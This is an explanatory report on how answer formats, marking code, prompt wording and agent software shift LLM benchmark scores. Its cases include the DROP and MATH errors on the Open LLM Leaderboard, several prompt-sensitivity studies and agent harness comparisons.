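The larger problem is that two models in one column may have answered in different formats. Under OLMES, Llama 2 7B scored 54.2% on ARC-Challenge in cloze format and Llama 2 13B scored 67.3% answering with letters, a gap of 13.1 points. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where both models used cloze, the gap was 6.3 points. The two evaluations also used different solved examples and normalisation, but the change of format probably explains much of the difference between the gaps. OLMES uses each model's better score from the two formats, so a model's score can jump when it learns to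 answer with letters.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the institute's OLMo 2 models, follows OLMES with one exception: it tests MMLU and some other multiple-choice benchmarks only by having models answer with a letter, because all the relevant models do much better that way. This saves computing time and ensures that every model answers those benchmarks in the same format. Since the institute created both OLMES and OLMo 2, this use is weak evidence of whether other developers will adopt the standard.

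### DROP: a repeatable score that was wrong

DROP is a 2019 reading benchmark in which models must find facts in a passage and then count, sort or calculate with them. When Hugging Face added it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on other benchmarks. Hugging Face's post about the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, traces the low scores to two faults.

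The first concerned numbers. In one case the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", two line breaks and then the start of a new passage. The marking code processed this in several steps:

- It split the text at spaces and certain other characters, but not at line breaks, so "10" stayed attached to the next word, "Passage".
- It tried to convert each piece to a standard number format. The reference answer became "10.0", but the combined piece was not a number and stayed as it was.
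- Later it separated the words, which left "10" in the model's answer. This did not match "10.0", so the model got no credit.

The second fault was that the software ended the model's output at the first full stop. It cut an answer of 12.25 to 12, and no model in the detailed analysis got a decimal answer right. The fault also hurt good models' scores because these models copied the layout of the solved examples, so after answering they started a new passage and continued until its first full stop.

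The extra text lowered their F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the reference words that the model produced. If a model gives a correct one-word answer and adds nine other words, these shares are 0.1 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} = 0.18$$

The model would get 18 points out of 100 for a correct answer.

To test the explanation, Hugging Face cut each saved output at the first line break and scored it again. The new scores correlated closely with the models' results on other benchmarks. But cutting the outputs could not restore the missing decimals, and Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half the examples to get correct scores. The leaderboard's full update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

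After discussions with EleutherAI, Hugging Face concluded that lm-eval had followed DROP's official code very strictly, and removed the benchmark until someone wrote a better version. The official code convincingly explains the number fault, but it explains the full stop less convincingly. DROP predates the practice of prompting models with solved examples, so its creators had little reason to specify where a model should stop writing.

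The second item on lm-eval's list, following an official implementation, can therefore preserve a mistake. Anyone who ran the task would have got the same low scores, and matching results from different laboratories would have seemed to confirm them. But the public code and saved outputs also allowed outsiders to find the mistake.

### Marking 3,751 models again

A larger correction followed in February 2025. The leaderboard's mathematics test contained 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH, and each prompt included five solved examples. Models had to end each response with a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is". The software extracted the answer, converted it to a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference answer.

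Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes errors in finding, interpreting and comparing answers. The old software found no answer in "So it's 1/9" because the response lacked a fixed sentence that the software required. It also could not interpret "100%" and did not accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3. Hugging Face replaced it with its own Math-Verify by changing three lines of code, then re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models.

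On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box command that the old software could not read. Some models gained nearly 90 points on an algebra section. The top four places in the overall ranking did not change, but many models rose by 200 places or more, about 5% of the list. Where many models have similar scores, a modest gain could be enough to move one that far.

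The uneven gains are the strongest evidence that the old test partly measured formatting. An error that lowered every model's score by the same number of points would not have changed the ranking. Some of the lost points did reflect a real failure, because the models had seen five examples of the required sentence and did not follow them. Whether that failure should count depends on whether the test is meant to measure mathematics or the ability to follow a format. Hugging Face wanted to measure mathematics, but its post does not report how often Math-Verify accepts wrong answers, so the new scores may also contain errors.

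### Tuning models to the leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard, now inactive, gave every model the same tests and published the code, so developers knew exactly which format to prepare for. Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned their models to match it, for example by targeting the separator tokens in particular versions of lm-eval. These tokens divide one part of a prompt from the next, and learning them does not make a model better at science or mathematics.

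"Lessons from the Trenches" does not name the models or measure how much they gained. But Falcon-7B scored more than 50 points lower on ARC-Easy in the letter format than in the cloze format, so training that taught it nothing except how to answer with letters could have raised its letter-format score by tens of points.

The OLMo 2 developers guarded against a related problem by setting aside four benchmarks and not using them for any development decision. These benchmarks can reveal whether the model was tuned to particular questions, but they are less useful for detecting tuning to a format, because the held-out multiple-choice questions use the same letter format as OLMo 2's MMLU test.

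## Whether newer models are as sensitive

Most of the large shifts described so far come from models released in 2022 and 2023. Researchers at the time usually saw them as a weakness of the models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing details such as separators, capital letters and spacing shifted LLaMA-2-13B's scores by up to 76 percentage points. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats this sensitivity as well established, citing a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which rewording the instructions changed the ranking of 20 models.

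### Marking what the model writes

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested four open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They prepared 12 prompt templates for each of six benchmarks. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question.

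They then compared two ways of marking. The first was each benchmark's usual method, which was log-likelihood scoring for multiple choice and fixed rules for written answers. The second used a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to mark written answers on every benchmark.

On ARC-Challenge, the open model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 28 points under log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

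To see whether the models kept their order, Hua and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates. For *K* models, where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and one swap between neighbours in a ranking of four models gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all 66 pairs of templates. For its last column, human markers checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

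| Benchmark | Models ranked | Correlation, usual method | Correlation, model judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | All 7 | – | 0.81 | 88% |

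The multiple-choice comparison changes both what is measured (probabilities or a written answer) and how it is marked, so the results do not show that the judge itself made the difference. A third test, in which a simple rule marked the written answers, would have separated the two effects.

The templates suggest that letting the model write out its answer matters a great deal. Five of the 12 ask for a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction will give most of its probability to the word "I" at the start of its answer. The most probable option label at that point may be a poor guide to the option the model would have given after the phrase. Gemma-2's lowest score was at chance, like Falcon-7B's score in the letter format.

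On the other benchmarks, both methods mark written answers, so the effect of the marking is clearer. The rule for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counts shared words, so it gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". Replacing this rule with the judge raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, where the rule checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, the judge made almost no difference.

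Using a model as the judge raises the Key Problem again, because a language model has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also marked its own answers. Hua and colleagues therefore had three students each mark 3,600 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict was about 0.98 or higher on four benchmarks, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The students agreed with each other about as poorly on NarrativeQA. These results are good evidence that the judge is reliable on short answers, although the sample included none of Gemini's own answers.

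The judge also cut the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer training alone does not explain the stability. But Llama-2-7B-Chat had been trained to follow instructions, unlike the base models that Biderman and colleagues tested. That training does seem to reduce sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all instruction-trained models were less sensitive on ARC than their base versions.

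"Lessons from the Trenches" claims that small evaluation choices change benchmark scores, and the experiment supports this. On the same questions, changing the template moved Gemma-2's score by 65 points under a common scoring method. But the experiment is evidence against the further claim that trivial changes to the prompt change what a model knows, since Gemma-2 wrote correct answers to about 90% of the ARC questions with every template.

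That conclusion is weaker for harder questions. On GPQA, the correlation for the four open models reached only 0.50 with the judge, and the template affected whether Gemma-2 was right on nearly half the sampled questions. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 on GPQA, but that includes the three commercial models. All three scored well above the open models on ARC-Challenge, and a similar gap on GPQA would make much of the ranking easy to reproduce.

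### A span of 75 points

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An et al., 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports an average span of 74.7 points across valid rewordings, based on tests of eight open models on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks.

The upper end of the span is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one version, and the lower end is the share it answers correctly in every version, including the original. The gap between them is the share of questions it gets right in some versions and wrong in others, not the difference between the scores from two prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. The upper end of its span was 99.2% and the lower end was 38.2%.

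A span can be this large even if no wording is harder than another. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any version of any question correctly, independently of the other versions. With the original and 20 rewordings, the chance that it gets every version of a question right is

$$0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$$

The lower figure would be about 34% and the upper figure almost 100%, a span of 66 points. But the model would score close to 95% on any single version of a 500-question benchmark, with a standard deviation of about one point. Adding more rewordings would widen the span without changing the standard deviation.

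The 74.7 points therefore cannot be compared with the 0.5 points for Gemma-2. The human marks that Hua and colleagues collected are a better comparison. Across their six benchmarks, 73% of the sampled questions had the same mark under every template, so the equivalent span is 27 points. But Thakur and colleagues used more versions, about 20 rewordings per question on average, and reworded the question itself. They also used different models and mostly different benchmarks.

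Software chose which types of rewording to use for each question based on features such as numbers and names. Mistral Large then wrote the new versions, for example by changing the tone, retelling the problem from a chef's point of view or splitting it into smaller questions. GPT-OSS-120B discarded versions that it judged to have a different answer from the original, and Llama 3.3 70B graded the responses. When Thakur and colleagues tried other models in these roles, the ranking of the most fragile models hardly changed, but the average span fell to between 60 and 62 points.

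No person checked the rewordings or the marks, and one printed example looks doubtful. The original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. The paper prints the rewording with some text left out, and the printed part consists of questions with none of the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information. If the full rewording also omitted the measurements, Phi-4 was right and GPT-OSS-120B should have discarded the question.

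Splitting a problem into smaller questions did the most damage, turning 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 11.7% for adding spaces or line breaks. Largely the same changes did the most harm across the eight models, so the errors are not just random. But faulty rewordings would also produce this pattern, and only a human check could show how common they are.

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on the wording, because they lose more correct answers than they gain when it changes. Much of that imbalance is due to their high starting scores, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points but can lose up to 95.

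### Rankings under other wordings and prompts

For someone choosing between models, a change in their ranking matters more than a shift in all their scores. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested how rewording questions affects 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings of almost every question, then drew 1,000 random mixtures with one version of each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on most of the mixtures.

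The order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least about 95% of model pairs kept their order. This is partly because the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, which left few pairs close enough to swap.

Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable next token as the answer, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. But the instructions and answer format stayed the same throughout, so a fault in the format would have affected the original questions too. Scores may have been lower on the reworded questions because models had memorised the original wording, or because some rewordings, which nobody checked by hand, were less clear.

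Changing the prompting method can have a larger effect on rankings. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on six models and seven benchmarks, using Stanford's HELM. One was HELM's standard prompt, another put the same instruction in a different layout, and a third also asked for written reasoning. The last two added automatically chosen examples, and one of them also rewrote the instructions. When each model got its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

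| Benchmark | Models | HELM's standard prompt | Each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1% / 76.3% | 78.4% / 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0% / 81.1% | 84.2% / 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench, medical calculations | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% / 21.0% | 34.7% / 35.3% |

The MMLU-Pro scores have margins of error of about three points, so that swap could be due to chance. The change on MedCalc-Bench is much clearer, because a 13-point lead disappeared. Nearly all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement came when it was prompted to reason in writing. The same prompt barely affected o3 Mini, which is already a reasoning model. With the standard prompt, the benchmark had therefore compared a reasoning model with one that had not been asked to reason.

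Changing only the layout raised the average score across all models and benchmarks from 60.5% to 61.4%, and asking for reasoning raised it to 66.2%. More elaborate methods added almost nothing. Aali and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes models less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. There are exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, for example, one automatically optimised prompt that also asked for reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 68.5% to 56.5%.

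### Agents and the software around them

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line and reading the results. Whoever evaluates an agent must also choose its system prompt (its standing instructions), the software that connects the model to its tools, and the computer the agent runs on.

*GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez et al., 2026) tested agents on environmental questions that require map tools. A new version of the system prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 25.8% to 48.4% (from 24 to 45 of the 93 tasks) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 30.1% to 41.9%.

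These figures come from single runs. Chance is unlikely to explain all of Haiku's gain, because the standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 4.3 points for the nine models in the main comparison. Gemini's gain is less certain, because the model averaged 48.0% in three other runs with the new prompt, which differs from its single-run score with that prompt by half the reported improvement.

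Marking faults like those in DROP and MATH also affect agents. The test software didn't recognise the format Gemma-3-27B used to call tools. When Diaz-Ireland and colleagues corrected this, the model's score roughly tripled from 5.7%.

Published comparisons of agent software often rest on single runs too. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one program and 55.4% with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line. But Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that repeating an identical run could move a score by 2.2 to 6.0 points on a programming benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. The 5.7-point difference on Terminal-Bench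 2.0 could therefore be largely chance.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used such reruns as their baseline. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with three widely used programs: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software. They counted how many of the 45 hardest tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse.

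| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The agent software | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent averaged 0.2 points across four models.

Some combinations of model and program still produced large differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two programs on the larger set, probably in part because it does not let the model continue when a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) similarly found that the choice of program hardly affected two models, but that a third scored 5.8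 to 7.5 points lower with one program than with the others. Evaluators cannot correct for the program with one fixed adjustment, because its effect depends on the model.

Liu and Han compared finished products, so their results do not rule out that a poor system prompt can have large effects. Such a prompt may have hurt Claude Haiku 4.5's performance on the map tasks.

Computing resources can also affect scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allocations and found that scores differed by six points between the largest and the smallest, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures up to about three times the specified resources. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with ample resources and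 then chose time, processor and memory limits that would not affect the scores.
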